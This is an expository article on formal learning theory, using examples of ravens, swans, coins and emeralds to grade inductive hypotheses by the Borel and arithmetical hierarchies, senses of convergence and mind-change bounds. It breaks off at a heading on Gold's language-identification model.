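# Formal learning theory: grading inductive problems by arithmetical and Borel complexity

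## Inductive problems and the two hierarchies used to grade them

Formal learning theory is the mathematical study of what an inquirer can find out from an endless sequence of observations. Learning theorists take a question, such as whether all ravens are black, and describe every possible sequence of observations. They then try to prove either that some rule for drawing conclusions reaches the right answer on every sequence, or that no rule does. The subject belongs partly to epistemology and partly to computer science. In its classical form, it does not use probabilities, unlike the learning theory that Leslie Valiant founded in 1984, which deals with conclusions that are probably approximately correct given a random sample.

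"Reaching the right answer" can mean several things, some much weaker than others. The main result is that each meaning matches a level of the Borel hierarchy and the arithmetical hierarchy, two classifications from mathematical logic. A question's level therefore measures how hard the question is to answer by observation.

The underlying idea is that a good method gets to the truth in the long run. Lin's *Convergence to the Truth* traces it to Charles Peirce in the 1870s. Hans Reichenbach gave it a mathematical form, taking science to be a search for the long-run frequencies of events. Reichenbach argued that the "straight rule", which takes the frequency observed so far as the estimate, converges to the true frequency if any method does. Reichenbach's student Hilary Putnam extended the argument beyond frequencies. In 1963 Putnam used a diagonal argument to show that Rudolf Carnap's inductive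 logic would not always arrive at the true generalization, and in 1965 worked out what it means for a program's successive guesses to settle on the answer to a mathematical question. E. Mark Gold published the same notion in 1965 and applied it to language learning in 1967. Schulte's *Logically Reliable Inductive Inference* (2005) credits Gold with reaching it independently. Kevin Kelly's *The Logic of Reliable Inquiry* (1996) then matched the senses of success to the levels of the Borel hierarchy, which Kelly called "a system of mathematical cubbyholes" (quoted in Genin 2018, *The Topology of Statistical Inquiry*).

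### Watching ravens

An ornithologist observes ravens one after another and notes whether each is black. If the work never stopped, the notes would form an infinite sequence, called a *data stream*. At any time, the ornithologist has only a finite initial part of it. As Lin explains, an endless stream of black ravens represents a world in which every further raven would be black, however long the search went on, so no one has to actually search forever.

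A *hypothesis* is a claim whose truth depends only on the data stream, so it can be identified with the set of data streams on which it is correct. "All ravens are black" is then the set whose only member is the stream in which every raven is black, and "some raven is not black" is the set of all other streams. Both claims concern only the ravens that are observed. The inquirer's *background assumptions* are also a set of data streams, those the inquirer treats as possible. In this example, the set includes every sequence of black and nonblack ravens.

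A *method*, or learner, is a rule that gives a conjecture for every finite beginning of a data stream. The conjecture can be a hypothesis or a question mark, which stands for "no opinion yet". An *ideal method* is any such rule, including one that no machine could follow. A *computable method* is one that a computer program can carry out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Basic Formal Definitions* gives these definitions in symbols.

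The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002) describes two methods for investigating whether all ravens are black. The bold method answers "all ravens are black" after the first black raven and switches to "not all" if a nonblack one appears. The skeptical method never goes beyond the evidence, so it gives a question mark while every raven observed is black and "not all" once one is not. The bold method eventually settles on the right answer on every possible data stream. The skeptical method fails only on the all-black stream, where it never gives an answer. However, the bold method does not provide certainty. If all ravens are black, an ornithologist who follows it has the right answer from the first bird onwards but can never know that the next bird will not be white.

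### Certainty and the open sets

A hypothesis is *verifiable with certainty* if every possible data stream on which it is correct has a finite beginning that rules out all the possible streams on which it is false. It is *refutable with certainty* if its negation is verifiable with certainty, and *decidable with certainty* if it is both verifiable and refutable with certainty.

"Some raven is not black" is verifiable with certainty, because one white raven is enough. It is not refutable, because if it is false, an observer sees only black ravens, and any finite number of them is compatible with a white one appearing later. "All ravens are black" is refutable but not verifiable. "The third raven is black" is decidable. In general, a hypothesis is verifiable exactly when its negation is refutable, since evidence that establishes a hypothesis also refutes its negation.

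Refutability in this sense differs from Karl Popper's falsifiability, which requires only that a theory could conflict with some possible observation. The hypothesis "the first raven is black and some later one is not" is falsifiable, because a nonblack first raven would conflict with it. But it is not refutable with certainty, because if all ravens are black, it is false and no finite evidence ever shows that. Conversely, a tautology counts as refutable with certainty, because it is true on every stream, even though no observation could conflict with it.

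Background assumptions can change whether finite evidence can verify a hypothesis. One example, related to Nelson Goodman's "grue" puzzle, is the hypothesis that the first two emeralds an inquirer examines are green and all later ones are blue. If any sequence of colours is possible, no finite evidence verifies this hypothesis. But if the inquirer treats as possible only the all-green stream and the streams that switch once from green to blue and stay blue, seeing the first blue emerald in third place verifies it.

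The union of any number of verifiable hypotheses, even infinitely many, is verifiable. Suppose H is such a union, so that H is correct exactly when at least one of the hypotheses is. On any data stream where H is correct, one of these hypotheses is correct, and some finite beginning of the stream establishes that hypothesis and therefore H.

Now let H be the intersection of finitely many verifiable hypotheses, so that H is correct when all of them are. If H is correct on a stream, then for each hypothesis, some finite beginning of the stream establishes it. Because there are finitely many hypotheses, one of these beginnings is the longest. It contains all the others, so it establishes every hypothesis, and hence H.

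This argument breaks down for an infinite list, since there may be no longest beginning, and the intersection may not be verifiable. For example, "the first raven is black", "the first two ravens are black" and so on are all verifiable, but their intersection, "all ravens are black", is not. The rules are reversed for refutable hypotheses, so any intersection of them is refutable, and so is any finite union.

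A topology on a set is a collection of its subsets, called *open* sets, that contains the empty set, the whole set, every union of open sets and every finite intersection of open sets. The verifiable hypotheses meet these conditions, the first two trivially, so they are the open sets of a topology on the data streams. The refutable hypotheses are their complements, the *closed* sets.

Schulte and Juhl (1996), in *Epistemology, Reliable Inquiry and Topology*, define a limit point of a hypothesis as a data stream along which the evidence never refutes it. A closed set contains all its limit points, so a hypothesis is closed when it is true on every data stream that never refutes it. "Some raven is not black" is not closed, because the all-black stream is one of its limit points but does not belong to it. Schulte and Juhl find the same structure in Sextus Empiricus, who objected in the second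 century that a survey of some particulars cannot establish a universal claim, because one of those left out may contradict it.

### The Borel hierarchy

Most interesting hypotheses are neither open nor closed. The *Borel hierarchy* classifies them by how many rounds of complements and countable unions it takes to build them from sets of data streams consistent with finite evidence.

In *The Randomness of Empirical Data, the Simplicity of Hypotheses, and Extreme Priors*, Schatz (2015) uses "fan" for the set of all data streams that share a given finite beginning. Every verifiable hypothesis is a union of fans, because each stream in it has a finite beginning that establishes the hypothesis, and every stream in the fan of that beginning also belongs to the hypothesis. A countable union always suffices because there are only countably many finite sequences of observations.

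- **Level 1.** Borel Σ1 sets are the countable unions of fans, that is, the open sets. Borel Π1 sets are their complements, the closed sets. "Some raven is not black" is Borel Σ1.
- **Level 2.** Borel Σ2 sets are the countable unions of Π1 sets. Borel Π2 sets are their complements, or equivalently the countable intersections of Σ1 sets. Schulte and Juhl have an example from physics. Suppose that each year physicists report whether they have discovered a new kind of elementary particle. "There are only finitely many kinds" is the union of "there are none", "there is at most one", "there are at most two" and so on. Each of these is refutable, so the union is Borel Σ2.
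- **Level 3.** Borel Σ3 sets are the countable unions of Π2 sets, and Borel Π3 sets are their complements, the countable intersections of Σ2 sets. Someone tosses a coin forever, and the hypothesis is that the share of heads tends to one half. This means that for every margin, however small, there is a toss after which the share stays within that margin of one half. "From toss n on, the share stays within the margin" is refutable. The union over all n is Σ2, and the intersection over all margins is Π3. The hypothesis belongs to no lower level.

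At each level, Δ marks the sets that are both Σ and Π, so the Borel Δ1 sets are the hypotheses decidable with certainty. Each level includes everything below it. When background assumptions exclude some streams, a hypothesis takes the level of the simplest set that agrees with it on the remaining streams. This is why the emerald hypothesis moved from Π1 to Δ1.

Genin builds level 2 from slightly different sets, the intersections of an open set with a closed one. For example, "exactly one raven is not black" is the intersection of "at least one" and "at most one". For data streams, the two definitions give the same sets. An open set is a countable union of fans, and each fan is closed as well as open, so the intersection of an open set with a closed one is a countable union of closed sets. Genin's definition also works in spaces where open sets are not unions of closed ones.

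### The arithmetical hierarchy

The *arithmetical hierarchy* limits the method to what a machine can do, a restriction not imposed so far. Its levels come from counting the quantifiers ("there is" and "for all") in front of a condition that a program can check.

*The Computable Testability of Theories Making Uncomputable Predictions* (Kelly and Schulte 1995) uses a version of the hierarchy for hypotheses in which the program may read the data stream as well as ordinary numbers, but must decide after reading a finite part of the stream. A hypothesis is arithmetical Σ1 if it has the form "there is an n such that" followed by a condition that such a program can decide, and arithmetical Π1 if it has the form "for all n" followed by such a condition. Two alternating quantifiers give level 2 and three give level 3, with Σ if the formula begins with "there is" and Π if it begins with "for all".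 Only alternations raise the level, so "there is an n and there is an m" is no harder than a single "there is", because a program can search through all pairs of numbers.

The earlier examples fit easily. "There is an n such that the nth raven is not black" is Σ1. "There is a year n such that for all later years m, year m brings no new particle" is Σ2. The claim about the coin begins "for every margin there is an n such that for all later m", which makes it Π3. (Margins of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on are enough, so this too is a quantifier over numbers.)

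"There is" corresponds to a countable union and "for all" to a countable intersection. The arithmetical hierarchy also requires that a program be able to generate the sets being combined. The union of any collection of fans is a Borel Σ1 hypothesis, but it is arithmetical Σ1 only if some program can list fans that make up that union. So every arithmetical Σ1 set is open, as Schatz notes, and every arithmetical Σn set is likewise Borel Σn at each higher level. Some Borel Σn sets are not arithmetical Σn, but each of them becomes arithmetical Σn if programs may consult a suitable infinite table of facts.

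Suppose the observations are numbers, and the hypothesis is that the first one is the code of a program that never halts. An ideal method decides this after one observation, so the hypothesis is Borel Δ1. A computable method can only run the program and reject the hypothesis if the program halts, so the hypothesis is arithmetical Π1. No computable method can verify it, because the halting problem is unsolvable.

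The same scale also grades sets of numbers, where there is no data stream. "Program p halts" is Σ1 because it means that p stops at some step, and waiting for a program to halt is much like waiting for a white raven. A set of numbers is arithmetical Δ2 exactly when it is *limit computable*, meaning that some program, given any number, outputs a sequence of guesses about whether the number is in the set, and the guesses eventually settle on the right answer.

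Kelly and Schulte showed that a program can test a theory without being able to compute its predictions. They described a hypothesis that determines every observation in advance and that a computable method can refute with certainty if it is false, although no program can compute its predictions even in the limit. Their proof uses a result of David Hilbert and Paul Bernays. The hypothesis can be pictured as saying that a data stream goes through all the sentences of arithmetic and correctly reports whether each is true, along with the least example for each true sentence of the form "there is a number such that...". Exactly one stream does this, and no program can produce it. But a program can check a stream for errors. It can calculate the simple equations itself, check that a sentence and its negation have opposite reports, and check that each number given as an example fits the other reports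 and that no smaller one would do. If a "there is" sentence is reported false, the program can watch for a report that makes some instance true. By induction from simple sentences to complex ones, a stream that passes all these checks forever must be the correct one, so any stream with an error fails some check at a finite stage.

That failure may come long after the error, and a computable method that always drops the hypothesis as soon as the data refute it cannot test it, even in the limit. Suppose such a method settled on "true" along the correct stream. From that point on, a program could compute the stream by trying each possible next entry until the method answered "true", which it would do only for the right one. No program can compute the stream, so the method cannot settle on "true".

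### Senses of success

Kelly and Schulte treat a test of a hypothesis as a method that outputs 1 for "true", 0 for "false" or a question mark. The first 1 or 0 counts as the method's final answer. A method verifies a hypothesis with certainty if it eventually gives 1 as its final answer when the hypothesis is true, and never does so when the hypothesis is false.

Success *in the limit* does not require this commitment. A method verifies a hypothesis in the limit if its outputs settle on 1 for good exactly when the hypothesis is true. If the hypothesis is false, they may settle on 0 or keep changing forever. A method refutes a hypothesis in the limit if its outputs settle on 0 for good exactly when the hypothesis is false. It decides the hypothesis in the limit if it does both, as the bold method does for the ravens. These definitions set no advance bound on how long the outputs take to settle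 or on the number of *mind changes*, the switches from one conjecture to another.

Kelly's book has a weaker standard still, *gradual* success, in which the outputs are numbers between 0 and 1 and need never settle. A method verifies a hypothesis gradually if its outputs approach 1 exactly when the hypothesis is true. For the coin, a simple method is to output, after each toss, 1 minus the distance between the share of heads so far and one half. A method refutes a hypothesis gradually if its outputs approach 0 exactly when the hypothesis is false. Doing both at once is no easier than deciding in the limit, because rounding every output above one half up to 1 and the rest down to 0 turns a method that does both into one that decides in the limit.

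Each of these senses matches a level. For ideal methods it is a level of the Borel hierarchy, and for computable methods the arithmetical level with the same label. (Kelly and Schulte credit the computable half, for levels 1 and 2, to Gold and Putnam.)

| Level | Example | What a method can achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Δ1 | The third raven is black | Decide with certainty |
| Σ1 | Some raven is not black | Verify with certainty |
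| Π1 | All ravens are black | Refute with certainty |
| Δ2 | Exactly one raven is not black | Decide in the limit |
| Σ2 | There are finitely many kinds of particle | Verify in the limit |
| Π2 | There are infinitely many kinds of particle | Refute in the limit |
| Π3 | The share of heads tends to one half | Verify gradually |
| Σ3 | The share of heads does not tend to one half | Refute gradually |

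The labels switch at level 3, where verification corresponds to Π instead of Σ. This is because "the outputs approach 1" means "for every margin, there is a stage such that, at all later stages, the output is within that margin of 1", which is a Π3 pattern.

### Reliability as the standard

The approach is *reliabilist*, meaning that a method is judged by whether it reaches the truth on every data stream that the background assumptions allow, not just in the actual world. Carnap's inductive logic and much of Bayesian epistemology are concerned with whether conjectures are probable on the evidence or coherent with one another, but here neither property matters in itself. The only objection to the skeptical ornithologist is that in some possible world the question is never answered.

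Genin concludes that the impossibility proofs provide much of the justification for using methods that decide a question only in the limit. If no method can decide the raven question with certainty, then a method that decides it in the limit is as good as any inquirer can have, and rejecting it because it lacks certainty means giving up the best available way to reach the truth.

The standard objection, which Carnap raised against Reichenbach in 1945 and Wesley Salmon later pressed, is that long-run convergence does not restrict what a method does now. For example, a rule could set the chance of heads at 1 for the first thousand tosses, whatever happens, then switch to the straight rule, and it would converge just as well as the straight rule does.

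Learning theorists respond by requiring more than convergence wherever more is possible. Lin's example is stability, which requires that a method never abandon the truth once it has conjectured it. Suppose that after seeing only black ravens, a method conjectures that not all ravens are black. If the ravens stay black, it must eventually switch to "all ravens are black", or it will fail on the all-black stream. But a white raven may turn up after the switch, and in that case the method has abandoned the truth. So a method that is both convergent and stable never predicts a white raven after seeing only black ones. Stability therefore restricts what a method may conjecture in the short run, but only partly, since the method may still wait for one black raven or a thousand before it generalizes.

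## Whether all but finitely many swans are white

An ornithologist records the colours of swans, one after another, and every swan is either white or black. The hypothesis is that only finitely many of them are black. No finite record verifies or refutes this hypothesis, whereas a single white raven refutes "all ravens are black". After 100 white swans and 50 black ones, there may be no more black swans, or black swans may keep turning up forever. The same is true after any other finite record, so an inquirer cannot be certain of any answer.

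### Verification in the limit

The hypothesis is Σ2 in both hierarchies, for the same reason as the claim that there are finitely many kinds of particle. It is the union of the refutable claims "no swan is black", "at most one swan is black", "at most two swans are black" and so on.

A method can verify this hypothesis in the limit by outputting "true" whenever the latest swan is white and "false" whenever it is black. If only finitely many swans are black, then from some point on every swan is white and the method always outputs "true". If infinitely many are black, the method outputs "false" infinitely often, so it never settles on "true".

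This is enough for verification in the limit, although the method never settles on an answer if the stream alternates between white and black swans. No method is guaranteed to settle on the right answer both when the hypothesis is true and when it is false.

### The demon argument

Schulte and Juhl prove the corresponding result for particles by imagining a demon who watches the method's outputs and chooses the next observation accordingly. Against a method that is supposed to decide the swan question, the demon proceeds as follows:

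1. Show white swans until the method outputs "true".
2. Show one black swan.
3. Go back to step 1.

The demon shows a black swan each time the method outputs "true" and a white swan otherwise. If the method outputs "true" only finitely often, then only finitely many swans are black, so the hypothesis is true, but the method does not settle on "true". If it outputs "true" infinitely often, then infinitely many swans are black, so the hypothesis is false, but the method does not settle on "false". Either way, the method fails on the stream the demon produces.

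If the demon waits in step 1 for any output other than "false", the same reasoning shows that no method can even refute the hypothesis in the limit. The hypothesis is therefore Σ2 but not Π2.

The demon is only a way to describe a stream. A method is a fixed rule, so someone who knew the rule could work out its outputs and write down the whole stream before the first observation. Different methods fail on different streams, and the argument does not produce one stream on which they all fail. The argument also does not assume that the method is computable. A Bayesian might assign the demon's stream probability zero and disregard it, but a reliabilist counts every stream that the background assumptions allow.

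Alexander (2011), in *Highly Lopsided Information and the Borel Hierarchy*, presents the contest as a game. Alice chooses an infinite sequence of numbers in advance. Bob sees its terms one at a time and, after each one, guesses whether the sequence belongs to a given set. Bob wins if his guesses converge to the right answer, and he has a winning strategy exactly when the set is Borel Δ2.

Alexander then lets Bob learn, on each move, whether some statement about Alice's entire sequence is true. Δ1 statements do not help, because a finite part of the sequence would settle them anyway. With Δ2 statements, Bob can win for exactly the Δ3 sets, and each further level of statements adds one level of sets. The swan question becomes easy if Bob learns, for each n in turn, whether at most n swans are black. He guesses "infinitely many black swans" until one of these statements turns out to be true,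 and "finitely many" from then on.

Even when no method succeeds, a demon argument is not always available. Schulte and Juhl report Juhl's proof that if the axiom of choice and the continuum hypothesis hold, there is a hypothesis for which neither a reliable method nor a successful demon exists. Such a hypothesis cannot be Borel, because Donald Martin proved in 1975 that one side has a winning strategy in every infinite game of this kind with a Borel winning condition.

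Schulte (2001), in *The Logic of Reliable and Efficient Inquiry*, shows that any method that fails on some stream has a rival that succeeds on that stream and on every stream where the original method succeeds. The rival outputs the right answer for the chosen stream as long as the observations match it, and copies the original method once they do not. No method for the swan question succeeds on every stream, so every method can be improved in this way, and an inquirer cannot find one that succeeds on as many streams as possible.

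Belot argues in *Objectivity and Bias* that problems of this kind count against the tradition, going back to Reichenbach, of treating guaranteed convergence as the characteristic virtue of a good method. A reliabilist can respond either by accepting verification without refutation or by assuming more about the swans.

### Assuming that one colour is the rule

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds the assumption that either all but finitely many swans are white or all but finitely many are black. This excludes every stream on which both colours keep appearing forever.

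On the remaining streams, infinitely many swans are black exactly when only finitely many are white. "Only finitely many swans are white" is Σ2 for the same reason that "only finitely many swans are black" is. The hypothesis and its negation are now both Σ2, so the hypothesis has dropped from Σ2 to Δ2.

The encyclopedia's method for this problem starts with either conjecture, say that black is the rule. It switches to white when more than 70% of the swans observed so far are white, and back to black when more than 70% are black. Suppose white is the rule and 50 swans are black. Once all 50 have appeared, the share of white swans can only rise. It exceeds 70% by the 117th white swan, and from then on the method conjectures that white is the rule. The same reasoning works for any finite number of exceptions and for either colour.

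Popper's advice to keep a conjecture until the evidence refutes it would fail here. An inquirer who began by conjecturing that all but finitely many swans are white could count every black swan as one more exception, and so would never give up the conjecture, even if no white swan appeared again.

The method that goes by the latest swan also decides the question under the new assumption, but it changes its conjecture twice for every isolated exception. The 70% rule is steadier. For example, after 117 white and 50 black swans, one more black swan does not change its conjecture.

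However, no method can refute the new assumption, even in the limit. A demon can defeat any method by showing a white swan and then a black one each time the method outputs anything but "false". If the assumption is false, the 70% rule may not reveal it. On a stream that alternates between white and black, starting with white, the rule switches to "white is the rule" at the first bird and keeps that conjecture forever, because the share of black swans never exceeds one half. The method that goes by the latest swan keeps changing its conjecture, which at least gives the ornithologist a reason to doubt the assumption.

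### Kelly's theorem

The swan question is a special case of the theorem in Kelly's book that matches verification, refutation and decision in the limit to Borel Σ2, Π2 and Δ2. The theorem's short proof also shows where the methods for the swans come from.

Suppose that H is Σ2, meaning that it is the union of refutable claims C1, C2, C3 and so on. A method for assessing H starts with C1. After each observation, it outputs "true" if the data do not refute its current claim. If they do, it outputs "false" and moves to the next claim.

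If H is true, at least one claim on the list is true. The method moves past any false claims listed before the first true one, then outputs "true" forever. If H is false, the data eventually refute each claim, so the method moves on infinitely often and outputs "false" each time. For the claims "at most n swans are black", the method outputs "true" when the latest swan is white and "false" when it is black.

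Suppose some method verifies H in the limit. For each n, consider the claim that the method outputs "true" at every stage from n on. This is a claim about the data stream, because the stream determines the outputs, and a single output other than "true" at stage n or later would refute it. H is correct exactly when at least one of these claims is, so H is a countable union of refutable claims, which makes it Σ2.

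Swapping the outputs "true" and "false" turns a method that refutes H in the limit into one that verifies its negation, so the result for Π2 follows from the one for Σ2. A method that decides H in the limit both verifies and refutes it, so H must be both Σ2 and Π2. Conversely, suppose H is both. Then H is the union of refutable claims C1, C2 and so on, and its negation is the union of refutable claims D1, D2 and so on. A method can go through these claims in the order C1, D1, C2, D2 and so on, find the first that the data have not refuted, and output "true" if it is a C and "false" if it is a D. It eventually settles on the first correct claim in the list, which is a C exactly when H is correct.

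For the swans, the C claims set a maximum number of black swans and the D claims a maximum number of white ones. The method then conjectures that the more common colour so far is the rule, with ties going to white. So the proof itself yields a majority rule, though with a threshold of one half instead of 70%. (The proof also works for computable methods and the arithmetical hierarchy, provided that a program can generate the lists.)

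The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes the theorem to show what is right in Popper's view. Inquiry can reach the truth about a hypothesis that is not itself refutable, but only if the hypothesis breaks up into refutable claims that a method can work through. The encyclopedia compares this with Imre Lakatos's account of science, in which researchers add auxiliary hypotheses to a general programme to get something they can test.

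The theorem extends to questions with more than two answers. Suppose that exactly one of countably many hypotheses is correct. A method can identify the correct one in the limit, meaning that it settles on that hypothesis for good, exactly when every hypothesis is Σ2. The negation of each hypothesis is the union of the others, so if they are all Σ2, they are also all Δ2.

Baltag, Gierasimczuk and Smets (2016), in *On the Solvability of Inductive Problems*, show that a more orderly procedure does just as well as working through an arbitrary list. Their agent ranks the possible states of the world by plausibility before seeing any data. It then discards the states that the observations rule out and believes whatever is true in all the most plausible ones that remain. This procedure satisfies the AGM axioms, a standard set of conditions for rational belief change named after Carlos Alchourrón,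 Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson.

Baltag and colleagues prove that if any method solves a question in the limit, some agent of this kind solves it too. For the swans, the agent could rank streams with fewer exceptions as more plausible. After 100 white and 50 black swans, the most plausible remaining streams have 50 exceptions, all black, so the agent believes that white is the rule.

The result also covers observations that are not items in a fixed sequence, such as increasingly precise measurements of a physical quantity. No method can identify the exact value of an arbitrary real quantity in the limit, but many coarser questions about it are solvable.

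### Gradual success

Some claims about swans cannot be verified even in the limit, such as the claim that white has limiting frequency r, meaning that the share of white swans among those observed tends to r. Even when r is 1, this differs from the claim that only finitely many swans are black. If the 10th, 100th, 1,000th swans and so on are black and the rest are white, infinitely many swans are black, but the share of white swans still tends to 1.

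The hypothesis that white has limiting frequency r is Π3, like the earlier one about the coin. No method verifies it in the limit, because a demon can make any method fail. Suppose r is 1/2. The demon starts a sequence in which the share of white tends to 3/4, and waits until the share is close to 3/4 and the method outputs something other than "true". It then does the same for 5/8, 9/16 and so on, getting closer to each target than it did to the one before. If one of these waits never ends, the method settles on "true" on a stream where the hypothesis is false. If every wait ends, the share tends to 1/2 and the hypothesis is true, but the method outputs something other than "true" infinitely often and so fails to verify it.

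Gradual verification requires only that the outputs approach 1 exactly when the hypothesis is true, and this is possible for every Π3 hypothesis. Such a hypothesis is a countable intersection of Σ2 hypotheses S1, S2, S3 and so on. By Kelly's theorem, each of these has a verifier, a method that verifies it in the limit. After m observations, a gradual verifier for the intersection counts how many of the first m verifiers in a row, starting with the first, now output "true". If the count is c, it outputs c/(c + 1).

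If all the S hypotheses are true, each verifier eventually settles on "true", so the count grows without limit and the outputs approach 1. If S5, say, is false, the fifth verifier outputs something other than "true" infinitely often. Each time, the count is at most 4 and the output at most 4/5, so the outputs do not approach 1. For the limiting frequency of white, Sk is "the share of white eventually stays within 1/k of r", and its verifier outputs "true" whenever the current share is within that margin. For a Σ3 hypothesis, applying the same construction to the negation and subtracting each output from 1 gives a method that refutes the hypothesis gradually.

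These outputs are not probabilities. They can fall to 0.5 after reaching 0.99, and an inquirer can never be sure that they will stay high.

Background assumptions can make this problem much easier too. Schulte and Juhl consider a coin whose limiting frequency of heads is known to be either 1/4 or 3/4. Always conjecturing the value closer to the share of heads observed so far decides between them in the limit. The level drops from Π3 to Δ2 because, under this assumption, "the limiting frequency is 1/4" is equivalent to "from some toss on, the share of heads stays below one half". The method also works for any finite number of possible frequencies. No finite run of tosses refutes any of them, and Popper replied to this difficulty that scientists in practice use probability statements as if they were falsifiable. Schulte and Juhl answer that the difficulty lies with the method of conjecture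 and refutation, since a different method reaches the truth without any such convention.

### Exactly two black swans

Decidability in the limit allows any finite number of mind changes, but some questions need only a few. One example is the hypothesis that exactly two swans are black, with no restriction on the streams. The obvious method outputs "false" until the second black swan appears, then "true", and returns to "false" if a third appears, so it makes at most two mind changes.

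No reliable method can guarantee fewer changes. A demon shows white swans until the method outputs "false", then two black swans followed by white ones until the method outputs "true", and then a third black swan. The method must eventually give each of these outputs, because otherwise it would fail on a possible stream.

The *difference hierarchy* grades hypotheses by the number of mind changes they require. A hypothesis is at level n if there are n open sets, each containing the next, such that the hypothesis is correct on exactly those streams that belong to an odd number of them. Level 1 consists of the open sets, and level 2 of the differences between two open sets. "Exactly two swans are black" is at level 2 because it is the open set "at least two are black" minus the open set "at least three are black". "Exactly two swans are black, or at least four" is at level 3.

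A hypothesis is at level n exactly when some method that starts with "false" can decide it with at most n mind changes. Given such a method, let the kth open set be "the method changes its mind at least k times". This is verifiable because any k changes occur within finite data. The method's final output is "true" exactly when the number of changes is odd. Conversely, a method can start with "false" and change its output each time the data verify another of the n sets.

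Some questions are decidable in the limit but lie outside every finite level. If we assume that all but finitely many swans are the same colour, a demon can show white swans until the method conjectures white, then black swans until it conjectures black, and so on for any finite number of rounds. The method must eventually switch each time, because the assumption allows the current colour to continue forever. It changes its mind only finitely often on each possible stream, but no fixed number of changes is enough for all streams.

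Some other problems without a fixed bound are easier. In one that Schulte credits to Kelly, called "Hypergrue", emeralds may change between green and blue several times. If the first change comes at position t, at most t more can follow, so there is no bound at the start, but there is one as soon as the first change appears. Learning theorists measure such problems with infinite ordinal numbers. A method starts with an ordinal and must lower it with every mind change, and because ordinals cannot decrease forever, the mind changes must end. The swan problem has no ordinal bound either, because the demon could go on forcing mind changes indefinitely and the ordinal would have to fall at each one.

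The question about exactly two swans also shows that mind changes can lead away from the truth. Suppose the stream contains three black swans. The method starts with "false", which is right, switches to "true" at the second black swan, and returns to "false" at the third. The demon can force any reliable method to make these switches, so no reliable method can be stable in Lin's sense here. *tol methods and success*, notes on a course of Kelly's, compares the initial "false" to the beliefs in Edmund Gettier's puzzles about knowledge, which are true but not for the reason the believer has. The remedy in the notes is to have the method output its reason as well as its verdict. If its outputs are "none", "one", "two" and "three or more", it abandons a false count at each black swan.

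### Simplicity ranks and Ockham's razor

This finer question illustrates a connection between mind changes and Ockham's razor, the principle that one should prefer simpler hypotheses. The possible answers are that no swans are black, that exactly one is, that exactly two are, or that three or more are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy ranks them by repeated elimination:

| Stage | Answer that finite evidence can now establish | Rank |
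|---|---|---|
| All four answers are possible | Three or more | 0 |
| "Three or more" is gone | Exactly two | 1 |
| "Exactly two" is gone | Exactly one | 2 |
| Only "none" is left | None | 3 |

A higher rank means a simpler hypothesis. The ranking depends only on which evidence is compatible with which answer, so translating the problem into a different vocabulary does not change it. This matters because Goodman's puzzle seems to show that simplicity depends on language. "All emeralds are green" is a short sentence in English, but the rival hypothesis that all emeralds are green at first and blue later can be just as short in a language with a single word for that property.

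The highest rank in such a problem, here three, equals the smallest number of mind changes that a reliable method can guarantee not to exceed. A further theorem shows that any method achieving this minimum conjectures only the simplest answer compatible with the evidence, and drops it only when the evidence refutes it. The method may give no answer for a while.

To see why, suppose that a method has seen only white swans and conjectures that exactly one swan is black. A demon keeps showing it white swans until it changes its conjecture to "none", as it eventually must. The demon then shows three black swans, each followed by enough white ones for the method to update its count. The method has now changed its conjecture four times, one more than necessary.

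The elimination procedure needs the detailed answers. Because "no" covers both too few black swans and too many, the procedure gives the question "exactly two: yes or no" a maximum rank of 1, although the question requires two mind changes. Schulte's criterion, based on structures called "feathers", handles both detailed and yes-or-no answers. The possibilities form a 0-feather for an answer if that answer may be false. They form a 1-feather if there is a stream on which the answer is false and, at every stage of that stream, the answer that is true on it could still turn out to be false. Each higher level adds another such step. If the possibilities form an n-feather for an answer, a reliable method that starts with that answer may have to change its mind n + 1 times.

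None of this implies that the world is simple. Kelly compares the simplest hypothesis to a highway, since back roads also lead to the destination but with more turns.

The idea also applies to particle physics, where conservation laws explain why some reactions never occur. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the method that minimizes mind changes adopts laws that permit every observed reaction and rule out as many unobserved ones as possible. With n known particles, it changes its mind at most n times. On the available data, its predictions exactly match those of the conservation laws in the Standard Model, including conservation of electric charge and baryon number.

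### How far the reply to Salmon reaches

Learning theorists can answer Salmon's objection, that convergence permits any behaviour in the short run, by counting mind changes. In the emerald example, the emeralds are either all green or switch once from green to blue, possibly arbitrarily late. A method that conjectures "all green" until a blue emerald appears changes its mind at most once. If a method ever predicts a future switch, a demon can show it green emeralds until it conjectures "all green" and then show it a blue one, forcing at least two changes. So a method that guarantees at most one change, which is the best possible guarantee, never predicts blue after seeing only green.

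Such a method may still wait a long time before it predicts anything. Schulte rules out this waiting by adding speed as a goal. A method is inefficient if some other reliable method settles on the truth at least as early on every possible stream and earlier on at least one. Schulte and Kelly proved that the only reliable, efficient method for the emeralds that is also optimal in mind changes is the natural one, which conjectures "all green" from the start.

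This result assumes that the switch has no latest possible date. If the inquirer knows that any switch must come by the hundredth emerald, they can avoid changing their mind by waiting until then, so steadiness and speed conflict. If speed takes priority, the rule that predicts a switch at the hundredth emerald has as good a guarantee as the rule that predicts green.

The result also depends on judging methods by their worst case. Schulte considers comparing methods' mind changes on each data stream instead. By that standard, a reliable method can be optimal only if the evidence is certain to settle the question eventually, so no reliable method is optimal for a real problem of induction.

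Statistical hypotheses pose another difficulty. The ranking procedure requires some answers that finite evidence can establish, but even a million tails in a row are logically compatible with a coin that has a 90% chance of heads. *The Topology of Statistical Verifiability* (Genin and Kelly 2017) extends the topological approach to such cases, using a different notion of verification.

The reply to Salmon fails for the swans, even though the problem involves no statistics. If one colour is the rule, no reliable method has a bound on its mind changes, so they all tie in the worst case. The elimination procedure cannot start either, because no finite evidence establishes either answer. Requiring fast convergence does not help much. A method that conjectures white for the first thousand swans, whatever their colour, and then goes by the latest swan is reliable. It is also efficient by Schulte's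 standard, because at every stage there is some possible future in which its current conjecture is true and it never changes its mind again. So neither counting mind changes nor requiring efficiency rules out a method that still conjectures that white is the rule after 999 black swans in a row.

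## Identifying a language from its sentences

The swan questions had only a few possible answers or, at most, one for each number of exceptions. In 1967 Gold applied the same idea of success to the question of which language a set of sentences belongs to, which has a much richer set of possible answers. *A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Tewari, 2025) traces Gold's model partly to an interest in how children learn to speak. Children hear many correct sentences, but adults rarely tell them which sentences are incorrect.

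### Gold's model

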